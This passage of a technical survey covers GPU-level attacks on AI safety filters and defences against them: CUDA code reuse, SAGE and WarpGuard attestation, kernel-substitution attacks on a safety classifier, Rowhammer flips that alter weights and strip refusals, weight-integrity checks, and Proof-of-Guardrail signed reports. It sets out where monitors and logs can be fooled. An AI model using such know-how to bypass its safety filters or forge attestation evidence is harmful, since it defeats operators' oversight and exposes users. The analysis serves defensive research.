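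*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) confirmed that code reuse works on GPUs. The library that every CUDA program loads contains enough reusable pieces of code for an attacker to perform any computation. The available defences are weak. NVIDIA's compiler can place secret values on the stack to detect overflows, but it leaves them out of some vulnerable functions. The GPU randomizes memory addresses only when the program starts, so an attacker can learn them from a leak or by repeated guessing.

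Many GPU kernels have nothing to hijack, though. Compilers often merge small functions into their callers or keep return addresses in registers, where an overflow can't reach them. Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 125 compiled CUDA files and found no return or indirect jump to protect in 86 of them. That paper, *WarpGuard: Protected-Site Control-Flow Integrity for CUDA SASS Binaries*, describes a different system from the WarpGuard in this section's title. Roels and colleagues found that cuBLAS, cuDNN and Torch, which many neural networks use, contain only fragments that an attacker would have to combine with code from elsewhere. A classifier built from standard libraries is probably a harder target than one with custom GPU kernels.

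### SAGE: checking the code before it runs

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, describe a way to check a GPU kernel's code without a secret key in the GPU. The verifier runs on the same machine, inside an enclave protected by SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. The check has four steps:

1. The enclave loads a small checking program onto the GPU and sends it a random challenge.
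2. The checking program uses the challenge to compute a checksum of its own code.
3. The enclave checks that the answer is correct and that it arrived on time.
4. The checking program agrees on a secret key with the enclave and hashes the user's GPU kernel with SHA-256. If the hash is right, the GPU kernel can run.

The timing matters because a modified checking program could keep a clean copy of its code and compute the checksum from that copy. Redirecting every read to the clean copy takes extra instructions. The genuine program keeps all 108 of the A100 GPU's processors busy, so there is no idle time to hide the extra instructions.

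In the main test, a normal run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the enclave's limit was 0.4964 seconds. Adding one no-op instruction to the checksum loop raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds. The enclave would detect that change, but the time exceeds the limit by only 0.2 milliseconds.

The version that passed this test lacks a defence that SAGE needs. An attacker could run a modified checking program in one place while it computes the checksum of an intact copy in another. To prevent this, the genuine program has to rewrite part of its own code as it runs. The A100 has no instruction for reloading changed code, so the team forced a reload by making the loop too long for the GPU's instruction cache. This cut the GPU's utilization to 75%, which leaves time for an attacker's extra instructions. Another version reached 100%, but the enclave's processor took 39 minutes to compute the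 expected answer. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding a reload instruction.

SAGE also trusts the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, the software that programs use to control the GPU. Neither runs inside the enclave, even though SAGE is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system. The team suggests moving both into the enclave in future work.

SAGE prevents anyone from substituting a different GPU kernel between the check and the launch, because the checking program calls the user's GPU kernel directly. The GPU kernel then runs at its normal speed, but the check takes about half a second and must be repeated before running another GPU kernel. In the Blackwell tests described earlier, a chatbot launched 181 GPU kernels for one step of text generation. Checking each launch separately would add about a minute and a half per step.

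SAGE can't detect what happens after the GPU kernel starts. An unmodified GPU kernel with a buffer overflow passes the check, and an attacker can then hijack it. Because GPU code is writable, an attacker might also change the code after SAGE has hashed it.

### Five attacks on a program that uses a GPU

WarpGuard records the execution path on both the CPU and the GPU and links the two records. Researchers at NVIDIA and the universities of Oxford and Southampton published it in July 2026. Lindenmeier and colleagues divide the attacks they want to detect into five classes. The examples here assume that the safety filter's classifier runs on a GPU.

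| Class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hijacks the CPU program | An overlong prompt makes `score_prompt` return to line 4 |
| B | Hijacks a GPU kernel | An overflow inside the classifier skips part of the scoring |
| C | Alters a GPU kernel before the CPU sends it to the GPU | A patched classifier gives every prompt a low score |
| D | Launches a different, genuine GPU kernel | A spam classifier scores the prompt in place of the safety classifier |
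| E | Changes the number of threads in a launch | The classifier processes only half of the prompt |

CPU-side control-flow attestation, such as C-FLAT, covers only class A. The CPU treats a GPU kernel's code as data to copy, so classes C, D and E can leave the CPU's path unchanged. Recording the GPU's path as well may not help. In class D, for example, the spam classifier works correctly and follows its own control-flow graph, so the verifier has to know which GPU kernel the CPU program was supposed to launch at that point.

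### One record for 32 threads

A GPU kernel can have thousands of threads, and recording each one's path separately would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs group threads into warps of 32, and all the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard can use one record to describe them all.

Suppose the classifier runs 16,384 threads, and each passes through 100 blocks of code. Recording every thread would take 1,638,400 entries. The threads form 512 warps, so WarpGuard needs only 51,200.

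Threads in a warp can take different sides of a branch. If threads 0 to 19 take one side and threads 20 to 31 take the other, the GPU runs the two groups in turn and keeps a 32-bit mask of which threads are active. The lowest-numbered active thread writes the record, so thread 0 writes one for its group and thread 20 writes one for the other. The log therefore includes every path that any thread takes.

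Each record is 16 bytes long:

| Field | Size | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 32 bits | The function that the warp is in |
| Offset | 32 bits | The block of code within that function |
| Processor | 16 bits | The part of the GPU that is running the warp |
| Warp | 16 bits | The warp on that processor |
| Active mask | 32 bits | The threads that are taking this path |

WarpGuard can write a record at the start of every code block, or only at the start of every function. The function-level log is much smaller but much less detailed.

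### Tying each launch to a permitted GPU kernel

Before deployment, someone runs WarpGuard's analysis on a trusted copy of the program to produce a combined control-flow graph:

$$CFG_{comp} = (CFG_{cpu},\ G,\ P)$$

$CFG_{cpu}$ is the CPU program's control-flow graph, $G$ is the set of control-flow graphs for its GPU kernels, and $P$ is a set of launch policies. Each policy covers one launch site, a place in the CPU program that launches a GPU kernel. It lists the hash of the permitted kernel and the permitted launch configuration (the number of thread groups and the number of threads in each).

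When the program runs, a trusted component called the prover intercepts each launch and sends the verifier a launch record:

$$(ctr,\ hash_k,\ config_k,\ (thread,\ address))$$

Here $ctr$ is a counter that numbers the launches, $hash_k$ identifies the GPU kernel, and $config_k$ is the launch configuration. The last pair identifies the CPU thread and the launch site. The prover labels the GPU's path records with the same counter, so the verifier can match each record to its launch.

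The verifier then makes three checks:

1. **CPU path:** Each CPU thread must follow the edges of the CPU program's graph. A forbidden jump indicates class A.
2. **Launch:** The GPU kernel's hash and the configuration must match the policy for that launch site. A mismatch indicates class C, D or E.
3. **GPU path:** Each warp must follow the edges of that GPU kernel's graph. A forbidden jump indicates class B.

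Suppose the chatbot server has both a safety classifier and a spam classifier. The CPU program launches the safety classifier at address `0x4a10`, with 64 groups of 256 threads. An attacker changes a pointer in memory so that the same line of code launches the spam classifier instead. The dangerous prompt isn't spam, so it scores 0.05 and the filter lets the model answer.

The CPU followed its normal path, and so did every warp in the spam classifier. But the launch record contains the address `0x4a10` and the spam classifier's hash, and the policy for that address permits only the safety classifier. The table compares this launch with others at the same address.

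| GPU kernel's hash | Configuration | Verifier's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 64 × 256 | Permitted |
| Spam classifier | 64 × 256 | Class D, because the GPU kernel is genuine but not permitted here |
| Not in $G$ | 64 × 256 | Class C, because nobody approved this code |
| Safety classifier | 32 × 256 | Class E, because half the threads are missing |

This works only if the two classifiers use different code. Neural networks often share GPU kernels, such as those for multiplying matrices, and differ only in their weights. The attacker could then leave the GPU kernel alone and give it the address of the spam classifier's weights. WarpGuard's launch record doesn't include that address, so the verifier would accept the launch. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU.

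### Results on the Jetson

The WarpGuard prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It uses DynamoRIO to add recording code to the CPU program and NVBit to add it to GPU kernels. Both tools work on compiled programs, so WarpGuard can trace closed-source libraries like TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models.

WarpGuard's main security test reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues. The GPU kernel `k1` uses a function, `sum1`, that adds 1 to a value. An overflow in `sum1` overwrites its return address so that the GPU runs `sum2`, which adds 10. `sum2` is part of the kernel, so its code blocks are in the graph, but the verifier still detected the attack because no permitted edge leads from the end of `sum1` to `sum2`.

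The overhead was high. The table shows the factors by which runtime increased for the SPECaccel benchmarks and throughput fell for eight TensorRT models.

| Test | Recording every code block | Recording only function entries |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel | 2.4 to 128 times, mean 39.3 | Mean 26.7 times |
| TensorRT | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

Some of the highest SPECaccel overheads come from very short programs. One normally finishes in 0.56 seconds, but NVBit spent 63.7 seconds adding recording code to its GPU kernels. A server would mostly see this delay at startup. The program with the lowest overhead, 2.4×, launches the same GPU kernel 1,000 times and normally runs for 17.8 seconds.

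Most of the overhead comes from the tools. The programs were nearly as slow when NVBit inserted recording code that did nothing. Better tools or hardware could make WarpGuard much faster without changing its design.

Lindenmeier and colleagues understate the overhead when they call it moderate. With block-level recording, the image classifier ResNet-50 still processed 20.5 images per second, which might be enough for a slow robot. But the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny processed only 0.22, or one image every four and a half seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot to rely on to avoid obstacles. Function-level recording is more practical, since ResNet-50 processed 82.1 images per second with it. The team didn't test a language model.

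### What the prototype doesn't check

The prototype automates only the GPU path check. It collects the CPU's path but doesn't verify it, because earlier research already covers that. It also has no launch policies, so a person has to look through a printed list of launches for violations. The hijacked return is therefore the only attack that WarpGuard has detected in a test. For classes C, D and E, Lindenmeier and colleagues argue from the design that the verifier would detect attacks.

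The GPU path check can also miss hijacks. WarpGuard writes a record only at the start of a code block, so a jump into the middle of a block leaves no record of that block. The verifier would detect the jump only if the next recorded block didn't fit the graph. Function-level recording misses more, since an attacker could jump past a function's entry and run the rest of the function unrecorded. In the reproduced attack, the GPU entered `sum2` at the beginning, which is the easiest case to detect.

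The verifier also lets a function return to any place that calls it, so it would miss some hijacked returns that C-FLAT catches by matching each return with its call.

Some AI software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, can compile new GPU kernels while it runs. WarpGuard can't check these because it has no graph or hash for them in advance. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave both these kernels and code injection to future work, even though Guo and colleagues showed that code injection is possible on GPUs.

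WarpGuard's security depends on trusting the prover, the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime. In the prototype, however, the prover runs in the same process as the program being checked, so an attacker who hijacks the CPU program could alter the prover and send the verifier a record that hides the attack. A product would need to isolate the prover better.

On its own, WarpGuard does not protect against a hostile host. If it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, load-time measurements could cover the guest's operating system, the driver and the prover, and the host couldn't easily replace these components. But an intruder who took over the guest's kernel could still forge WarpGuard's evidence, and nobody has published a test of the combination.

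### A hash that leaves out too much

WarpGuard identifies GPU kernels with a 64-bit hash from the FNV family, which is fast but was not designed to resist attackers. *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Noll, Vo and colleagues, 2026) recommends against FNV wherever security depends on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash. WarpGuard depends on this property, because an attacker who can write a malicious GPU kernel with the same hash as the safety classifier can get it past the launch policy.

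It's also unclear how much of the GPU kernel the hash covers. Lindenmeier and colleagues define it as a hash of each instruction's offset (its position) and opcode (the operation it performs, such as adding or comparing). This definition doesn't mention the rest of the instruction, which includes the operands, the registers and constants that the operation uses. In the 128-bit instruction format that Roels and colleagues describe, the opcode takes up 12 bits and the operands take up 80.

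Suppose the classifier's GPU kernel itself compares the score with the threshold, and one of its instructions contains the constant 0.8. If an attacker changes the constant to 1.1, the instruction keeps the same offset and opcode, so a hash of offsets and opcodes doesn't change. The path also stays within the graph, so WarpGuard would miss the change.

The prototype probably hashes only offsets and opcodes, because Lindenmeier and colleagues define the hash that way for both the design and the prototype. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the hash "covers all instruction bytes", in which case it would catch the change.

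Applying SHA-256 to the whole code would easily fix both problems. The extra computation would hardly matter, because the prover hashes each GPU kernel only once and reuses the result for later launches. But this reuse also means that if an attacker overwrites the code in GPU memory between two launches, the prover will report the old hash.

### Nowhere safe to keep the log

On a CPU, a TEE can protect the log from the program that the verifier is checking, but GPUs have no comparable place to store a log. WarpGuard keeps its log in memory that the GPU kernel can write to, so an attacker who hijacks the kernel could erase the log before the CPU collects it.

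Lindenmeier and colleagues offer two partial defences. The log can be anywhere in a large range of addresses, so the attacker has to find it, though Roels and colleagues' findings on address randomization suggest that a determined attacker could. The operator can also use a smaller buffer, which sends records to the CPU more often and gives the attacker less time. Lindenmeier and colleagues admit that this makes detection only probable.

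The amount of data makes the problem harder. One SPECaccel program produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 GB. An image-enhancement model produced 3.2 million records per launch, or about 51 MB, and overwhelmed both the verifier and the CPU thread that collects the records.

Hashing the path, as C-FLAT does, would avoid storing a log, but Lindenmeier and colleagues found that computing the hash on the GPU slowed real-time work too much. A single hash also wouldn't let the verifier check a long-running GPU kernel in stages.

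They therefore propose changes to future GPUs:

- A built-in hash engine could summarize the path without using the processors that run the program.
- Alternatively, the GPU could send the addresses it visits straight to protected memory on the CPU side.
- The GPU should stop memory from being writable and executable at the same time, which would prevent code injection.

A hash engine would probably need a separate hash for each warp, because the order in which warps run can vary. On the CPU side, the team suggests replacing DynamoRIO with the tracing built into Intel and Arm processors, which had less than 5% overhead in earlier studies.

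NVIDIA has no public hardware for tracing a GPU kernel's path. The closest new feature is the Hardware Event System in its Blackwell GPUs, which records when kernels run, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Release Notes*. A verifier would also need to know the path each kernel took. The feature didn't work with confidential computing at launch, though NVIDIA expected to remove that restriction.

AMD is further ahead. Many of its GPUs have hardware that can record the exact path a group of threads takes, as AMD's *Using thread trace* explains. But AMD built this feature to find slow code. It records detail from only one compute unit, a small cluster of processing cores, in each larger section of the chip, and it can lose data when there is too much. An attacker's threads could easily run on a compute unit that the trace doesn't cover. The feature shows that GPUs can record execution paths, so the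 main obstacles are coverage and secure storage.

### Stopping the hijack instead

The other WarpGuard paper, by Santos-Grueiro, presents control-flow integrity for GPUs. It was published a month before the paper in which Lindenmeier and colleagues write that they know of no such work. Santos-Grueiro's system checks a return address or jump target just before the GPU uses it and stops the GPU kernel if the value is wrong. In tests with corrupted return addresses and function pointers, it stopped the GPU before the forbidden jump.

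WarpGuard protects a jump only if it can work out the permitted targets from the compiled code, and it lists the rest as unprotected. An attacker can still swap one permitted target for another. The system trusts the CPU program and the GPU driver, so it doesn't address classes A, C, D or E. But it prevents much of class B without sending a log anywhere, which avoids the storage problem.

Another option is to catch the memory error that makes the hijack possible. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% on 44 programs, including two Llama language models. WarpGuard was tested on different programs, but its slowdown of 15.5 times or more is so much larger that an operator worried about GPU overflows should probably try CuSafe first.

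The launch record is the most useful part of Lindenmeier and colleagues' WarpGuard for an AI server, because neither alternative covers substituted GPU kernels. It's also small because it has one entry per launch instead of millions of path records. The team didn't measure the launch record's overhead separately, but it should be much lower than that of tracing every code block.

A verifier could also use launch records to enforce an order, such as requiring the safety classifier to run before the language model on each prompt. That would catch a server that skips the classifier, even if every individual launch is permitted. The records would have to identify the prompt, which they currently don't, and the prover would have to handle CUDA graphs, which submit many launches at once. The rule still wouldn't reveal a raised threshold or altered weights, because the same GPU kernels would run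 in the same order.

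## GPU memory faults: tampering with model weights while the code stays intact

An attacker can alter a classifier's weights without changing any GPU kernel, launch or branch. The safety filter still runs on every prompt and WarpGuard's records are all correct, but the filter gives dangerous prompts a score of 0.1.

An intruder who controls the guest can change model weights through the driver while leaving the code intact. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program with no access to the weights can also change them by exploiting Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips.

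### Rowhammer on a GPU

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the chip recharges every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster. If enough charge escapes before the next recharge, a bit in one of those rows flips. An attacker can therefore change a row without writing to it, even if it belongs to another program.

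*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced only eight flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip), but a single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy by 56% to 80% across the five classifiers tested. The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and dominates the rest of the calculation.

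Attacks improved quickly in 2026. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) averaged 129 bit flips per bank and caused flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s tested. *GeForge* (Wan) also caused flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. By August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached 14,311 flips per bank on an A6000.

The later attacks mostly target the GPU's page tables, which are also stored in GPU memory. A bit flip in the right place lets the attacker's program edit its own page table and then read and write any of the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes on to take over the host computer.

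| Attack | Cards with flips | What the attacker gained | With error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Damaged weights | Stopped |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | All GPU and host memory, if the IOMMU is off | Stopped |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | All GPU and host memory, if the IOMMU is off | Stopped |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on | Stopped |
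| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Control of the host | Still worked on the A6000 |

The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access.

An attacker with access to all of GPU memory can choose which weights to change, which is a much more useful way to alter a model's behaviour than flipping a random bit. According to studies cited in *LM-Fix* (2025), as few as 5 to 25 targeted bit changes can remove a language model's refusals.

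### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a short code alongside the data and checks it on every read. Lin and colleagues inferred from their GPUThor tests that the A6000 keeps one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct one flipped bit and to detect two. Three flips can look like one, and the GPU then mistakenly flips a fourth bit that was correct and continues with bad data.

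Earlier attacks produced so few bit flips that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor produces enough for this to happen regularly. With ECC on, GPUThor hammered four banks of an A6000 and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect.

A detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. The attack caused about one detected error an hour, which is a serious nuisance for an operator but safer than running a filter with damaged weights. However, the GPU takes around 10 milliseconds to stop, and the team used that delay to take over the host when the IOMMU was off. Only one error went undetected, and the team used it to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bit flips without crashing the card took about four days.

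ECC is still well worth having, because an attacker who gets only one silent error in four banks, at a location they can't choose, would struggle to alter a particular weight. But Hu and colleagues note that ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, and the cloud provider that rented out three of the GPUThor cards didn't let customers turn it on.

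According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA now advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors, and restrict untrusted programs. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning sign, but *GPUThor* reports that the count of these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so an administrator has to notice the rise early.

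ECC also can't detect tampering through ordinary writes, because the memory system calculates a new matching code whenever a program stores a weight. An attacker who has gained write access, through a corrupted page table or the driver, can replace the whole classifier without causing a memory error.

### Data-centre GPUs

The H100 and B200 use HBM, a different type of memory made of stacked chips. None of the published attacks has flipped a bit on an HBM GPU. GPUThor found no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, and the same group's first attack found none on an A100. NVIDIA also reported none on cards with HBM2e, according to The Next Web.

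HBM may still be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips flipped bits after about 20,000 activations of a row, and its own attack needed new techniques to flip any bits in GDDR6. *GPUThor* tried patterns designed for GDDR6, and a different memory chip may need different ones. It warns that the A100's error correction is only as strong as the A6000's, so an undetected triple flip would be just as dangerous on the A100 if anyone could produce one.

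Rowhammer also requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model. That can happen when a cloud provider shares one GPU among customers. It is less likely on an H100 that serves a single confidential virtual machine, unless the operator runs untrusted code there. For a chatbot on such a machine, the bigger danger is probably an intruder who exploits a bug in the model server and then overwrites the weights. A check on the weights would help against both attacks.

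### Why the other evidence looks normal

Suppose a tiny classifier has two weights and calculates

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

For a dangerous prompt, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.9 and the filter refuses. If an attacker changes the first weight to 0.1, the score is 0.4 and the model answers. In both cases the GPU performs two multiplications and one addition in the same order, so the classifier's execution path is identical.

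Some language models choose which parts of the network to run for each word, so altered weights could change that choice. But the verifier would have to run the original model to know which parts should run.

A load-time hash of the weights also remains correct. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a good version of this method, in which an open-source model server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in the attestation evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because it can read the server's code and check its measurement. An auditor can also certify a property of those weights, such as their score on a test of resistance to prompt injection. If someone later changes the weights in GPU memory, the hash and the certificate will still match, but the model answering requests will no longer be the certified one. The GPU's own report won't show the change either, because it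 doesn't cover the weights.

Rowhammer would also bypass defences that record or block writes, such as RATA or read-only pages on SEV-SNP, because it flips bits by making memory cells leak charge, without writing to them.

### Checking some of the weights

The simplest check is to divide the weights into blocks and store a checksum for each. Suppose a block contains the 8-bit weights 12, 7, −3 and 70, which add up to 86. If the top bit of the 7 flips, it becomes −121 and the sum drops to −42, which no longer matches the stored checksum. But two flips can cancel out. If 12 becomes 76 and 70 becomes 6, the sum is still 86. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker can arrange it, so a check against deliberate tampering needs a cryptographic hash or a secret key.

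Many published schemes save time by protecting only the weights that an attacker would probably choose. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes three:

- HASHTAG hashes the layers that an attacker's search would be likely to pick.
- RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights.
- NeuroPots plants decoy weights to attract the attack and puts checksums on those.

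All three defences assume that the attacker searches for the most damaging bits. The paper's own attack, CoarseHammer, accepts any flip within certain arrays of higher-precision numbers in the model, so it avoids the protected bits entirely. Most of these defences cover only the weights, so an attacker who knows what the operator checks will try other parts of the model, such as these arrays.

*LM-Fix* is more thorough because it tests the whole language model at once. It runs a short test input through the model and compares the result with reference data from the undamaged version. In its best configuration, it detected up to 99% of single bit flips and nearly all cases with more than two, while slowing the model by about 1% to 7.7%. These results are good for random faults, but they are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the test input and can look for changes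 that don't affect its result. The operator should therefore probably keep the input secret and change it often.

*AttestLLM* (2025) aims to stop people from running unauthorized models on a manufacturer's hardware, rather than to detect tampering with a model's weights. It hides a watermark in the weights of a language model on a phone or similar device, and a program in a TEE checks the watermark periodically while the model runs. In tests, the TEE recovered the watermark every time, and the check added 62 times less delay than the best earlier system. But a watermark spread over many weights would probably survive a change to 25 bits out of billions, while a hash of the weights would reveal it.

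Once a check fails, the operator can reload the weights from a protected disk. A tool like *BitFlipScope* (2025) can help the operator find what the attacker changed. It compares the damaged model with a clean copy and can locate the fault down to individual bits. Without a clean copy, it can identify only the part of the network that contains the fault.

### Recomputing the answers

A verifier could check the classifier's results instead of the weights in memory. The obvious way is to run a trusted copy of the classifier on a random sample of prompts, which has the same drawbacks as the spot checks for C-FLAT.

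There is a cheaper way to check matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Suppose the GPU multiplies a matrix of inputs $X$ by the weights $W$ and reports the answer $Y$. A trusted program on the CPU picks a secret random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether

$$Y r = X (W r)$$

This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, dates from the 1970s and detects a wrong $Y$ at least half the time. Using 20 independent vectors reduces the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. The program can calculate $Wr$ in advance from a clean copy of the weights, so the check can detect any change to the GPU's copy that affects $Y$.

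Multiplying 1,000 rows of input by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 billion scalar multiplications. The check takes about 8.2 million for one vector, or 164 million for 20, which is roughly 1% as many.

The multiplications are the easier part to check. The CPU also needs the inputs and outputs of every layer, which have to go through the encrypted channel in confidential mode, and it has to repeat the steps between multiplications. Because GPUs round their results, the CPU and GPU values rarely match exactly. The check therefore has to allow a small difference, and an attacker could try to keep the changes within that margin. Checking every prompt could be practical for a small classifier, but for a large language model the CPU could probably check only occasional samples.

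### What a full pass would take

Hashing all the weights again is more straightforward, and the time needed is surprisingly short. NVIDIA rates the memory of its 80 GB H100 at up to 3.35 TB per second, so the least time in which the GPU could read 80 GB of weights is

$$\frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.024\ \text{seconds}$$

Checking all the weights once takes 0.024 seconds, so one check a minute would use 0.04% of the GPU's time. Most language models read all their weights for each step of text generation, so a check needs about as much memory traffic as one extra step. If a model is spread over eight GPUs, each can check its own share at the same time.

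Computing a cryptographic hash takes longer than reading the data because it also does arithmetic on every block. SHA-256 processes 64-byte blocks, and 80 GB contains 1.25 billion of them. At roughly 1,500 integer operations per block, hashing requires about 1.9 trillion operations. An H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 15 trillion per second, so hashing would take at least 0.125 seconds, which is about five times as long as reading but only 0.2% of each minute. A real program would be slower, but it would still use less than 1% of each minute even if it took several times as long.

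This assumes that the whole GPU can share the work, which ordinary SHA-256 doesn't allow. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a single hash of 80 GB would use only one of the GPU's thousands of threads. At the speed Carpent and colleagues measured on their 1 GHz development board, it would take 38 minutes. The solution is to hash many blocks in parallel and then hash the hashes, as dm-verity does for disks.

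The operator could also hash a random 1% of the blocks every minute, which would take 69 minutes to give an even chance of finding one altered block. Hashing the blocks in order, 1% per minute, would be certain to find it within 100 minutes if it stayed altered. A full pass takes so little time that sampling hardly seems worth the delay.

Even with a full pass every minute, a chatbot that handles a million requests a day could send about 700 answers before the check found the change. An attacker who restores the original weights between passes has the same odds of escaping as malware on a device that uses ERASMUS. Restoring them is easy for an attacker who can write to GPU memory, but it would be difficult with Rowhammer alone because a given cell usually flips in only one direction. Hu and colleagues counted 379 flips in one test, of which 347 were from 0 to 1.

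The verifier also needs a correct reference hash. A server may convert the weights to another format or split them between GPUs as it loads them, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from the file. Either the measured server code would have to record the reference hash right after loading, or the deployer would have to work out in advance exactly how the weights will be arranged.

### The program that computes the hash

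The hashing has to run as a GPU kernel to finish in a fraction of a second, and NVIDIA's root of trust doesn't measure that kernel. A load-time hash can cover the file that contains the kernel, but not the copy in GPU memory, where Guo and colleagues found that code is writable.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues changed a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the models that used the library fell from as much as 80% to zero, although their weights were untouched. An attacker with the same access could alter the checking program just as easily.

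Including a fresh nonce in the hash wouldn't stop an altered checker from hiding changes to the weights. If the attacker has changed 25 bits, the checker only has to store their original values and substitute them as it reads the weights. It then produces the correct hash for the new nonce, even though the model is using the altered weights.

The guest could instead copy the weights back to the CPU and hash them there, using code that its own measurements cover. Copying 80 GB over a 64 GB/s connection takes at least 1.25 seconds, and encryption would add to that. The CPU would still depend on the driver and the GPU's page tables to send the weights the model is using, and GPUBreach begins by corrupting page tables.

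SAGE times a checksum, which might expose the extra instructions in an altered checker, but it has to occupy the entire GPU while it runs and it relies on a trusted driver. A better solution would be a signed measurement of the checker, taken by the GPU's hardware as the checker runs, but NVIDIA's attestation report doesn't include one.

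## Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting that a safety filter ran on each response

A user can't tell from a report on a server whether the safety filter screened a particular answer, because the operator may be sending most prompts to an unfiltered copy. In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California published *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, which describes a system that produces a signed report for each response.

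The system is meant for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. Many developers run agents as bots on platforms such as Telegram and advertise safety measures that outsiders can't check. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a web page about the system, gives the fictional example of an investment-advice agent that claims to fact-check its answers, although its developer has switched the fact-checker off and told the agent to promote the developer's own shares. Developers don't want to publish their agents, because the prompts are trade secrets, so the system has to prove that the filter ran while keeping the agent private.

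### From the prompt to the signed report

The prototype runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, a TEE in Amazon's cloud:

1. The developer starts an open-source wrapper program that contains the filter. Amazon's platform hashes it as it loads, giving a measurement $m$.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which $m$ doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a prompt $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response $r$.
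4. The wrapper requests a report on $m$ and a hash of the prompt and response, and the platform signs it:

$$\text{report} = \text{Sig}_K(m,\ \text{Hash}(x, r))$$

The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave, where the filter runs. The proxy waits for the whole answer instead of streaming it.

The user then makes three checks, which don't require contacting the developer. The signature must chain to Amazon's root certificate, $m$ must match the published wrapper, and the hash must match the prompt the user sent and the answer the user received. For the second check, Sahara AI tells users to compare PCR2, a value that covers the application code. The report also contains PCR0, which covers the whole enclave image. Comparing both is safer, because a modified operating system could interfere with the filter without changing PCR2.

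If an operator sends a dangerous prompt to an unfiltered copy of the agent, that copy can't obtain a report containing $m$. If the operator instead attaches a report from the filtered copy's answer to a harmless prompt, the hash won't match. This catches an operator who routes requests around the filter, which none of the path-tracing methods can do.

Proof-of-Guardrail works only if the user insists on a report for every answer. In the Telegram demonstration, the agent provides one when the user asks or when it judges the question important enough. A dishonest operator could send prompts containing the word "attest" to a filtered copy of the agent and everything else to an unfiltered one. Chat software could prevent this by checking every answer automatically.

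The Telegram version also leaves the prompt out of the hash. An operator could ask the filtered agent whether tap water is safe to drink, get the signed answer "Yes, that's safe", and give it to a user who asked about mixing two medicines. The main design prevents this by including the prompt in the hash.

### Tests and costs

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype uses them correctly. None of the tests attacked the wrapper while it was running.

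The delays come mostly from encryption and from the extra software that connects the enclave to the network.

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a content filter | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Generating answers for the content-filter test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki, a fact-checker | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Generating answers for the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

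Times varied a lot between prompts, so the percentages are approximate. Producing a report adds about 98 milliseconds, and checking one takes about 5.

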